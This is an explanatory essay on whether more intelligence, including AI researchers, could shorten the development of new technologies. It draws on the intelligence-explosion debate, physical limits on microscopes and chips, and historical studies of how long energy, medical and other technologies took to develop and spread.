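# How long paradigm-shifting technologies take to develop, and how the resources research needs grow with complexity

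## The claim that new technology takes time however intelligent the researcher

Paradigm-shifting technologies overcome the limits of an older method by working on a different principle. Quantum computers, for example, calculate with the quantum states of atoms or tiny circuits. Genetic modification changes an organism's DNA directly, whereas breeders could only choose among variants that arose. Both technologies have taken decades to develop, and people who forecast technology disagree about how much of that time better thinking could have saved. For example, if a million excellent researchers appeared tomorrow, how much sooner would a useful quantum computer or a new gene therapy arrive?

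A million extra researchers would presumably make new technologies arrive somewhat sooner. They would help with working out what to try next, which takes up part of researchers' time. But researchers also spend a good deal of time waiting for a workshop to make a chip, or for patients to show whether a treatment's effects last, and extra people could do much less to shorten those waits. This matters to forecasters because very capable AI may supply something like a million extra researchers. Such AI would turn ideas into working technology quickly if thinking is the slow part, but if building and testing are slower, it would mostly add to the list of things waiting to be built and tested.

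Development time here means the years from an invention's first laboratory demonstration to its first practical use. Diffusion is the technology's spread after that. A gene therapy has finished its development time once doctors begin giving it to ordinary patients, even if most of the world's hospitals will not offer it for another twenty years. Research effort is the number of researchers at work, or the spending on them adjusted for wages, so the million newcomers are a very large increase in it.

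A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the whole result however much the others improve. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives an example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be sped up without limit but the last tenth stays the same, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research projects. If ten years of development include one year of waiting that nobody can shorten, development will always take at least a year.

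### Good's intelligence explosion and Kruel's reply

The idea that intelligence might be enough by itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Some later versions of the argument include a timeline. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

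Good's argument is about design. He goes from a better design to a better machine without saying who builds the machine, from what materials, or how long that takes.

Alexander Kruel discussed this gap in a 2011 post on LessWrong, a forum where many members took the intelligence explosion seriously. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight sweeping for "unknown unknowns", discoveries that nobody yet knows enough to look for. A more intelligent researcher has a brighter light, which reaches further, but the discoveries may also lie further apart further out. An explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distances between discoveries. Kruel measured neither quantity, but saw no good reason to assume that the reach would grow faster.

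Kruel wrote that a mind could in principle work out a great deal by pure inference, but only with unlimited computation. A real one has to rely on "slow environmental feedback" and existing factories. To get better processors without some very advanced form of nanotechnology, a machine would need to buy shares in chip manufacturers and get them to make some. It would have to do this with the intelligence it had before the new processors improved it. One reader replied that a convincing business plan, or a front company, could raise the money on credit. That might pay for the factory, but the reply doesn't address how long the factory would take to build.

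Kruel made the point again the next year in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, using a thought experiment in which a hundred leading scientists and military strategists are sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They know far more than anyone around them, but they soon run out of ammunition, because making more takes an industrial civilisation. The thought experiment favours Kruel's conclusion by leaving out what a hundred such people might build in thirty years. It still shows that people can know how to make something and be far from able to make it.

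Some of the 2011 post is now out of date. Kruel asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that did this by playing against itself. The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of machine learning in games, all the strong chess and shogi programs before AlphaZero had relied on hand-coded knowledge of the particular game.

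So Kruel was too pessimistic about learning, but AlphaZero's success doesn't refute the point about slow feedback. Chess is about the easiest case there is, because its rules describe everything that can happen on the board. A program can therefore produce its own feedback by playing millions of games, as fast as its processors run. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the defects in a quantum chip or for a patient's immune system, so researchers have to find out by experiment how those behave.

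### The objection in four premises

Kruel's posts cover topics from evolution to the apparent absence of aliens and never set out the argument about time in order, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Each method has a limit, so large gains eventually need a new technology.
2. A new technology takes years of physical work that thinking cannot replace.
3. The resources needed for each further step grow with the complexity of the problem.
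4. Gains in intelligence do not outrun that growth.

The conclusion is that progress will be slower than intelligence alone suggests.

Kruel comes closest to stating the premise about growing resources, suggesting in the 2011 post that each increase in intelligence also raises the amount of computation needed for the next one. The premise that intelligence does not outpace that growth appears as a doubt in the searchlight passage. Kruel partly states the premise about physical work, in the remarks on feedback and chip factories, and partly raises it as a question, asking in the 2012 post how many insights depend on experiments that nobody can speed up much. Kruel never gives a number of years. The premise about limits is mostly an addition to Kruel's argument. Kruel separates improvements "within known conceptual bounds" from leaps that need a new discovery, but does not argue that every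 method reaches a limit. Kruel also reached a different conclusion, that the probability of an intelligence explosion is not easily above one percent.

The objection combines two arguments, and a reader can reject either one and still accept the other. The first is that progress will be delayed, because existing technology reaches limits, and getting past them sometimes requires a new kind of device that takes years to develop however much money and talent are available. The second is that progress will slow down, because research needs more and more resources and intelligence fails to keep up. This second argument would apply even to pure mathematics, where there is nothing to build.

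The premise that intelligence does not grow faster than the difficulty of the research is the hardest to judge. It contradicts an assumption of Good's that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A LessWrong commenter called antigonus stated the disagreement more exactly in the discussion under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011). Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the difficulty, measured perhaps in time, that a designer of intelligence *x* has in building a system of intelligence *y*. Almost everyone agrees that *f* falls as *x* rises while *y* stays fixed, since a more intelligent designer finds any given job easier. An explosion also requires *f*(*x*, *x* + 1) to fall as *x* rises, so each designer must get past its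 own level faster than its predecessor got past the level below, even though the job is harder. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be much better than a human at building one with an IQ of 190, but it won't necessarily do so faster than humans built the one with an IQ of 180.

Chalmers thinks the thesis fairly plausible. His evidence is that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements. That seems right, and antigonus adds that a basic computer is far less intelligent than its designer, so the example doesn't show whether designers can build something more intelligent than themselves.

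Thorstad's own case rests on an analogy with fishing. People catch the easy fish first, and the ones left in the pond are deeper down and warier. Thorstad argues that because this is "a feature of problems, not agents", using AI systems will not remove it. That is true, but a better angler may still catch the wary fish faster than a poor one caught the easy ones. The analogy shows that *x* + 1 gets harder to reach, but not whether the designer improves by more or less than the difficulty grows.

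A related disagreement concerns luck. Kruel held that intelligence and evolution both depend on dumb luck to produce anything truly new. The outline of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posted on LessWrong as *New report*, says nearly the opposite, that a mind smarter than ours would deliberately seek out and exploit gaps in present knowledge. A commenter under Kruel's post added that much innovation is engineering from known physical laws, where luck matters less. These views bear on what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes when only the thinking improves. Defining the term will not settle the disagreement, and people also dispute whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

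### A ceiling, a minimum duration and a rising price

People who debate this objection often conflate three claims: that progress has a limit, that it takes a minimum amount of time, and that it requires more and more resources. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Intelligence presumably has a limit, as skill at noughts and crosses does. In that game, correct play guarantees at least a draw, no strategy can guarantee more, and a child can find the correct play in an afternoon. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near that limit. If they are far from it, it would be a long time before the limit slowed anyone down.

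A hypothetical medical treatment shows how research can have a minimum duration. Doctors improve the treatment in versions. Each version is twice as good as the last and costs the same to develop, but the doctors must follow patients for five years before they know enough to design the next. Progress doesn't stop or become more expensive, but getting through three versions takes at least fifteen years, however talented the doctors are.

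The same thing happens to an argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion and distinguishes from Good's. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the new computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But suppose that six months of the first two-year cycle are spent making the chips, and that faster thinking does not shorten this step in later cycles. The cycles then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, never dropping below half a year. Ten doublings take about eight years instead of just under four. Computers still become about a thousand times faster, and their speed keeps doubling for as long as physics allows, but it no longer becomes infinite after four years.

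Computer chips are the usual example of progress that gets more expensive. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it, fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years because companies added enough people and money to compensate. A technology can also be physically possible but too expensive to make. Kruel gives the example of antimatter, half a gram of which would match the Hiroshima bomb but, by the figure Kruel cites, would take two billion years to produce.

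Progress that keeps getting harder is particularly easy to confuse with progress that has a ceiling, because "diminishing returns" describes both. Chalmers illustrates the phrase with a 10 percent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21 percent, so this example has a ceiling. If the gains instead shrink to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10 percent, and so on, there is no ceiling, though intelligence takes some six hundred generations to double. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore doesn't establish a ceiling unless it also shows how fast the gains shrink.

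Although each trial has a minimum duration, the million researchers could run a thousand trials at once. Each trial would take as long as before, but together they would produce many more treatments, so total progress would speed up. Parallel work fails to help only with serial steps, which cannot begin until an earlier step has produced its result.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the most optimistic forecasts, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. That could be true on average across all technology even if many projects involve waits that nobody can shorten, provided enough of them run at once. A particular gene therapy that needs three five-year trials in sequence would still take fifteen years.

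## Physical limits and how a new technology gets past them

The objection's first premise is that each method has a limit, so large gains eventually need a new technology. Testing this premise is easier if we separate two kinds of limit. A limit set by a physical law holds for every possible device. For example, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that light travels only about 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor. No design can fetch data from 20 centimetres away in that time. The limit of a method holds only for devices built on one principle. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which keeps propeller aircraft slower than sound, but jet fighters routinely exceed it.

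In the cases below, inventors got past the limit of a method without breaking the laws of physics. Many laws have the form "any device that does A has drawback B", and the inventors found a way to get the result without doing A. Quantum computers are similar. Simulating molecules takes an enormous amount of computation on machines that have to write out a quantum state in ordinary numbers, and quantum computers don't have to do that.

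### Light microscopes

A lens cannot turn the light from a single point into a perfect point. It produces a small blur, and if two points are too close together, their blurs merge into one. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how close is too close:

*d* = *λ* / (2 *NA*)

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 500 nanometres and a very good lens with a numerical aperture of 1.5, the limit is about 170 nanometres, which textbooks usually round to 200. The bacterium *E. coli* is about 1,000 nanometres long, so a microscope with this limit shows its outline but very little of its inside.

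For a long time, people tried to improve resolution by changing the quantities in the formula. Electrons have a far shorter wavelength than light, but electron microscopes are very hard to use on living cells. Other microscopes light the sample with a striped pattern or block out-of-focus light. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014), these light-based designs improved sideways resolution by a factor of two at most.

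The methods that won the prize use fluorescence. Biologists attach molecules to a cell that glow when a laser hits them. Abbe's limit stops a microscope from separating two of these molecules if both glow at once, and until the 1990s nearly everyone took it for granted that they would. Stefan Hell's method, which he proposed with Jan Wichmann in 1994, switches most of them off. One laser excites the molecules in an ordinary blurry spot. A second beam, shaped like a ring with a dark centre, then makes the molecules under the ring give up their energy before they can glow, so that only those in the middle still shine. The width of the glowing region is

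*d* = *λ* / (2 *NA* √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ))

where *I* is the brightness of the second beam and *I*ₛ is a constant that depends on the molecule. If *I* is 99 times *I*ₛ, the region is ten times narrower than Abbe's limit. Neither beam has a tighter focus than Abbe's formula allows.

Eric Betzig's method tells molecules apart by imaging them at different times. A weak pulse of light switches on a few of them, far enough apart that their blurs don't overlap. The centre of a single blur can be located to within much less than the blur's width, and the precision improves with the square root of the number of photons collected, so a hundred photons give a tenfold gain. The microscope records those molecules, bleaches them, switches on another few, and eventually combines all the positions into one picture. Betzig had proposed in 1995 to tell the molecules apart by colour, but that didn't work well enough.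 He could develop the later method only after he heard, in 2005, about a fluorescent protein that light could switch on.

Super-resolution microscopy overcomes the limit on telling molecules apart, though light still can't be focused any more tightly than before. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences is therefore right to describe the resolution limit as removed, and Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) is also right that Abbe's limit "still holds". The new methods have practical limits too. For example, very bright beams damage cells, and the review *Resolution in super-resolution microscopy* puts the resolution of current techniques at 10 to 150 nanometres.

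For most of the 121 years between Abbe's formula and Hell and Wichmann's proposal, microscopists treated the formula as a final limit on what a light microscope could show. So it can be hard to tell whether a limit can be overcome before someone has done it.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors allowed faster clocks without making chips much hotter. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. If engineers halve every dimension and the voltage, the capacitance also halves, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. The transistor can then switch twice as often while using a quarter of the power it did before, and four fit in the space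 of one. The chip does far more work but gives off the same heat per square millimetre. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

The voltage stopped shrinking because transistors leak a little current even when switched off. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over the barrier that should hold them back. Using a lower voltage without losing speed means lowering that barrier, and at room temperature each reduction of about 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power when chip features were a thousand nanometres across to about 10 percent at a hundred. With the voltage fixed, the halving in the example would give four times as much heat per square millimetre.

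New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026) dates the break to around 2005. Designers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Programs whose steps had to run one after another gained little from the extra cores. Designers later built more specialised chips, in which many arithmetic units share the same control circuits, and used fewer digits in calculations where the task allowed. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, but its clock runs at 1.83 gigahertz, about half the speed of the fastest desktop processors of 2005.

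The leakage limit applies only to switches that hold electrons back with a barrier. In the laboratory, researchers have made transistors that let electrons tunnel through the barrier and need less than 60 millivolts, but none has replaced the ordinary transistor. Energy efficiency kept improving anyway, but more slowly. According to figures Ho and colleagues cite, the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, while chip companies employed more and more researchers.

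### Landauer's bound

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. A bit that might be 0 or 1 is more disordered than a bit that is certainly 0. Total disorder cannot decrease, so when a computer resets the bit to 0, it must release enough heat to add at least as much disorder to its surroundings. The minimum is *kT* ln 2 per erased bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whatever the computer is made of.

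Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the switching energy of CMOS, the standard type of chip circuit, at about a million times the bound. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* gives only a few thousand times the bound per logical operation. The two figures presumably measure different things, since a bare transistor needs much less energy than a whole gate with its wiring. Ho and colleagues list a range for switching a gate that works out to roughly 35,000 to 35 million times the bound, which fits Thornton's figure better.

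Conventional chips will probably stop becoming more efficient long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimated, with wide uncertainty, that they could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. They multiplied the least energy a reliable switch could use by the number of switches in a simple operation, then added the energy needed to charge the wires and the energy lost to leakage. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023) put conventional CMOS only about a factor of ten from its ultimate limit. The estimates may differ partly because Sandia's covers only individual devices, while Ho and colleagues' also allows for leaner circuits and very low-precision arithmetic. If either is right, conventional chips will still use thousands of times more energy than Landauer's limit when they stop improving.

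An experiment on computer memory shows how a particular method can have a higher limit than physical law sets. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, measured the heat from erasing a cell of DRAM, a computer's usual main memory, while counting single electrons. Physicists can normally approach Landauer's bound by working very slowly, but this cell gave off more heat than the bound even when each step had effectively unlimited time. The cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, whose energy has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. A stored 0 and a stored 1 are like balls held partway up opposite sides. When erasure starts, the ball rolls to the bottom and its energy turns into heat, however slowly the steps are carried out. A memory with two separate low points, one for each value, can reach the bound.

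A computer can also get around Landauer's bound itself by not erasing anything. Ordinary addition erases information, because the answer 4 could have come from 2 and 2 or from 1 and 3. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found in 1973 that a computer could run a calculation forwards, save the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to undo its intermediate results rather than erase them. The simplest version takes twice as long, but Bennett later cut the extra time by using somewhat more memory.

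Such reversible computing could be useful well before chips get near the bound. Thornton explains that circuits can recover most of their switching energy if the voltage rises and falls slowly enough, and that doubling the time roughly halves the loss, so saving more energy means running more slowly. But a circuit that erases a bit can't return that bit's charge, so it loses the full switching energy, about a million times what Landauer's bound requires. In 2025 a test chip from the company Vaire Computing drew about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving is real, but tiny compared with the million-fold gap between full switching energy and the bound. Other designs might do far better. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*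 (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) reports simulations in which superconducting gates used 10 to 100 times the theoretical minimum energy, though keeping such gates extremely cold would take energy too.

### S-curves

A graph of a technology's performance over time often looks like a stretched letter S. Progress is slow while people work out how to make the thing at all, fast once they know what to improve, and slow again as the method nears its limit. A common formula for this is the logistic curve,

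*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date at which performance reaches half the ceiling.

On this view, a long steady trend is a chain of S-curves, with a new method taking over as each old one levels off. In computing, the standard example, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a total increase of about seventy billion times, while engineers moved from vacuum tubes to single transistors and then to integrated circuits. It seems very unlikely that vacuum tubes alone could have improved that much.

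It is much easier to draw an S-curve once the history is known than to use one for prediction. Two technologies might have the same early growth rate but performance ceilings of 100 and 1,000. When both have reached a performance of 1, they are growing at 99 and 99.9 percent of that early rate, respectively, which is too close to distinguish with any realistic data. At 10, the figures are 90 and 99 percent. The difference becomes obvious only at around 50, when the first technology is already halfway to its ceiling. The forecast also depends on the measure used. In 2005, a forecaster would have been right to expect a plateau in clock speeds but more growth in operations per joule.

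Chains of S-curves are even less useful for forecasting because they can fit almost any history. Any slowdown can be read as the end of one curve, and any speedup as the start of the next. Nothing guarantees that the next method will be ready in time, either. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, but Quanta Magazine reports that industry had little interest while ordinary chips were improving so quickly. One of the engineers, Michael Frank, left the field for a while.

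Calculating a limit from physics, as Abbe did, is better than guessing it from the shape of a curve. Even so, the two estimates of the limit for conventional chips differ by a factor of twenty.

### How soon the limits matter

The premise looks true of the methods described here, but it doesn't specify how soon "eventually" is. A method far below its limit can improve enormously without a new paradigm. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if it approached Landauer's bound. Its estimate for AI software is about a trillionfold, but this is much more speculative. It rests partly on a comparison with people, who seem to learn with perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the computation that training an equally capable AI might take.

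If operations per joule keep doubling every 2.7 years, a tenfold improvement would take about nine years and a 200-fold improvement about twenty. Physical limits therefore give little reason to expect a slowdown in the next few years, particularly in software. They would matter sooner if AI made research faster. If chips improved ten times as quickly as now, even the 200-fold improvement would take only about two years, and further large gains in efficiency would then require a replacement such as reversible computing.

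## How long new technologies have taken

Engineers at Bell Laboratories made a silicon solar cell in 1954. The next year they used cells of the same design to power telephone lines in Georgia, so development took about a year from first laboratory demonstration to first practical use. But commercial solar plants did not begin supplying the German grid until 1991, 37 years after the first cell, and solar power became widespread there only in 2009, after 55 years. Widespread use took about 130 years if the count starts in the late 1870s, when physicists established that light could produce a current in selenium.

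The dates come from *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), by Gross, Hanna and colleagues. Nobody disputes them, but the answer can be 1, 37, 55 or 130 years, depending on which dates are used as the start and end points. Most published averages also depend on the start and end points each study chooses.

### From prototype to widespread use

Gross and colleagues measured how long 13 technologies took to get from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the point when the number in use reached 20 percent of its peak in a leading market. For power stations, they used generating capacity instead of the number in use. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car.

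They also split each history at the point where the product first went on sale, or where the first commercial plant supplied the grid. Both parts had a median length of 18 years, though the medians of two parts need not add up to the median of the whole. The first part, which comes closest to development time, ranged from 5 years for the LCD television and the compact fluorescent bulb to 37 for solar cells. However, the telephone lines in Georgia show that first use can come long before the first sale to the grid.

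Electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years in total, compared with 27 for consumer products and other technologies that use energy. Part of the reason may be that power stations last for decades, so their owners are slow to replace them. But generating technologies also took longer to reach their first sale, at 24 years compared with 12. This is some evidence that large systems take longer to develop, though it is based on only four generating technologies, and the cost of solar cells was a major reason one of them took so long.

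Some of the figures reflect factors other than technical difficulty. European rules restricted the use of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990, and those 15 years count towards the 46 that efficient gas turbines took in Britain. Once the rules changed, the turbines went from market introduction to widespread use in five years. The car's 69 years depend partly on how much ownership grew later. The number of household vehicles in the United States kept growing until it reached 258 million in 2014, so the country passed 20 percent of that peak only in 1954, when it already had 53 million. If the number had stopped growing in 1960, the same method would have given an earlier date.

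### The formative phase

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied 16 technologies and found that the formative phase lasted 22 years on average. This phase starts when a manufacturer begins producing a series of units for sale, and ends when 2.5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology. It covers a different period from the 18 years before first sale, since most of the development is over by the time it starts. When they used the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end instead, the average rose to 75 years.

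Five technologies appear in both studies, which makes it easy to see how much the choice of clock matters:

| Technology | Years from prototype to 20% of peak use (Gross and colleagues) | Years from serial production to 2.5% of potential users (Bento and Wilson) | Years from earliest start to latest end (Bento and Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 69 | 23 | 82 |
| Wind power | 40 | 15 | 115 |
| Nuclear power | 39 | 13 | 22 |
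| Mobile phones | 29 | 14 | 55 |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 33 | 20 | 27 |

The studies also cover different places. Nuclear power's 39 years are for France alone, whereas Bento and Wilson counted reactors across the industrialised countries.

Bento and Wilson tested several possible explanations for why some formative phases last longer than others. They found that phases were shorter for technologies that could fit into what already existed, as wind turbines do when they feed an electricity grid. These ready substitutes averaged 17 years, against 31 for technologies that needed new infrastructure or new habits. Unit size made almost no difference, with averages of 22 years for technologies above one megawatt and 24 for smaller ones. Initial cost did not explain the differences either. Technologies whose units later grew much larger had shorter phases, the opposite of what Bento and Wilson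 expected.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies by judgement and counted differences as significant even if chance alone would produce them about one time in five. The group with the longer average has only six technologies, including the stationary steam engine, which took 85 years. The other five average about 20 years, not much more than the 17 for ready substitutes.

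Bento and Wilson's study gives a reason to doubt that size alone slows a technology down, but it doesn't show whether complexity does. It measures size in megawatts, whereas design complexity is the number of other parts that must change when one part changes. By that definition, a large boiler can be much simpler than a small processor. The study also leaves out any delay that complexity causes in the laboratory, because that comes before serial production begins. And three of its largest technologies, nuclear power, jet aircraft and a method of refining oil called fluid catalytic cracking, had short phases that owed a lot to the Second World War.

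### Medicine

Treatments that worked are much easier to trace than those that researchers abandoned. To avoid this bias, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started with the discoveries in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They collected 101 articles from leading basic science journals of 1979 to 1983 in which researchers clearly stated that their discovery had promise for treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had been tested in a published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using only one of the five extensively.

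After about twenty years, the typical promising discovery had not reached a randomised trial. A discovery with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. Discoveries moved into clinical testing about eight times faster when one of the authors worked in industry. This may be because companies supply money and organisation that universities lack, or because they pick the best prospects. How much of the delay money could remove depends heavily on which explanation is right, and the study's abstract doesn't distinguish between them.

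Contopoulos-Ioannidis and others published a different kind of measurement in 2008, which the surgeon David Gorski describes on Science-Based Medicine. They looked at treatments with at least one study that claimed a benefit and had over 1,000 citations, and measured the time from the first paper or patent describing the treatment to the highly cited study. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ran from 14 to 44. These gaps aren't the time needed to develop and license a drug, because some of the substances, such as vitamin E, had been available for decades before anyone claimed the benefit in question. Later research also contradicted many of the claims. For treatments whose benefits had held up, the median was about 17 years.

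Seventeen years is also the figure people usually quote for how long medical research takes to reach patients. Several estimates give that figure, but they measure different things. One covers the time from original research to use in practice, and adds together average delays from separate studies of each stage. One of those delays was a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the whole range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Another estimate comes from tracing chains of citations behind advances in the care of newborn babies. In a third, 17 years is only the upper end of a range for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. The agreement is probably a coincidence, perhaps helped by citation records and people's memories being less complete for anything much older.

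### Why the averages mislead

Apart from the 101 discoveries, nearly all of this evidence comes from technologies that succeeded. The resulting survivorship bias excludes slow successes as well as failures. Suppose ten inventions reach the laboratory in 1990, and five take 15 years to reach the market while the other five take 50. A researcher who collects successes in 2018 finds only the fast ones and reports an average of 15 years, when the true average is 32.5. Inventions that never reach the market have no development time, so even a correct average would not measure the chance of failure.

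Hindsight also affects the start date. Once a technology exists, a historian can always find an earlier idea that contributed to it, though nobody at the time could have known which ideas would matter. For wind power in Denmark, Gross and colleagues start in 1957, while the earliest start in Bento and Wilson's data is a turbine of 1887. Both choices are reasonable, so a writer can make the technology's development look slower or faster by choosing between them.

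The hardest problem for this report is that the figures don't separate time spent developing a technology from time spent waiting. Danish wind turbines were producing electricity in the 1890s, but serial production began only in 1977, and engineers did not spend all of those eight decades on a technical problem. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, separates two conditions for an invention, that it is technically possible and that there is a market for it. More intelligence might help a great deal with the technical condition, but an inventor with a working machine and no customers mostly needs cheaper fuel to run out, customers to become richer, or the law to change.

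There is some evidence that inventors rarely leave a technical opportunity unused for long. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and that most could not. The aeroplane, for example, needed an engine with enough power for its weight. If Potter is right, much of the time before an invention is spent waiting for other inventions that have to come first, and a cleverer aircraft designer in 1850 would not have helped much unless someone also built the engine. However, this method probably finds too few missed opportunities, because it is easier to see why an invention needed a particular predecessor than to imagine a route that nobody took.

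### Whether the delays are shrinking

The largest recent study is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. They estimated how long 31 technologies took to reach up to 139 countries after their invention. They report that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The organisation's summary, *How Do Technologies Diffuse?*, also describes digital innovations as spreading much faster than older ones.

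This is good evidence that some recent technologies have spread quickly, but much weaker evidence of how long they took to develop. The only technologies in the study from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G. Fink and colleagues date each one from its commercial launch, which leaves out the earlier years of laboratory work and standard-setting. By contrast, they date solar power from the 1954 cell and get an average lag of 56 years. Dating it from the first commercial supply to the German grid in 1991 would have given a lag of roughly 19 years.

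The data also end in 2023, so the longest lag they could include for 4G, launched in 2009, was 14 years, and countries that had not yet adopted it were missing. Even the headline figure is puzzling, because the estimates average 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G, and no other technology in the study dates from after 2000. The older technologies provide better evidence of a trend. Among those invented before 1990, the lag fell by about 0.9 percent for each later year of invention, far more slowly than the 5.7 percent that comes from the three mobile networks.

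Other studies give mixed results. Gross and colleagues thought newer products had become widespread faster than older ones, but wanted a larger sample before drawing conclusions. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases.

Two studies from 2026 measured the time from a scientific paper to a patent that builds on it. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* followed citations from papers funded by the US National Science Foundation and found an average of 8 years to the patent application. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* matched scientific phrases instead, and measured to the date the patent was granted. The median was 12.3 years when links were based on a single phrase and 7.9 years when they were based on combinations of four or more. These figures don't show whether the gap is shrinking. Since changing the matching rule changed the median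 by more than four years, a study would need to use the same rule throughout to detect a trend.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) doubts that much has changed. He thinks that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2026 the leading American company, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 driverless cars in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's traffic. Brooks's figures are rules of thumb from a long career, and there are exceptions. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release in 2022, though businesses can take much longer to change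 how they work.

### The atomic bomb

Even if 18 years is typical, development can go much faster when money is not a constraint, as it did with the atomic bomb. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced a much lighter element, which physicists soon explained as the nucleus splitting in two. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than seven years later. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, took about three of those years.

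The Manhattan Project spent roughly two billion dollars, over 80 percent of it on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. Nobody knew which way of producing the material would work, so the project tried several at once. It began building the Hanford plant when chemists had made only tiny specks of plutonium. In peacetime, a company would have finished the experiments first to avoid wasting money on a plant it might not need.

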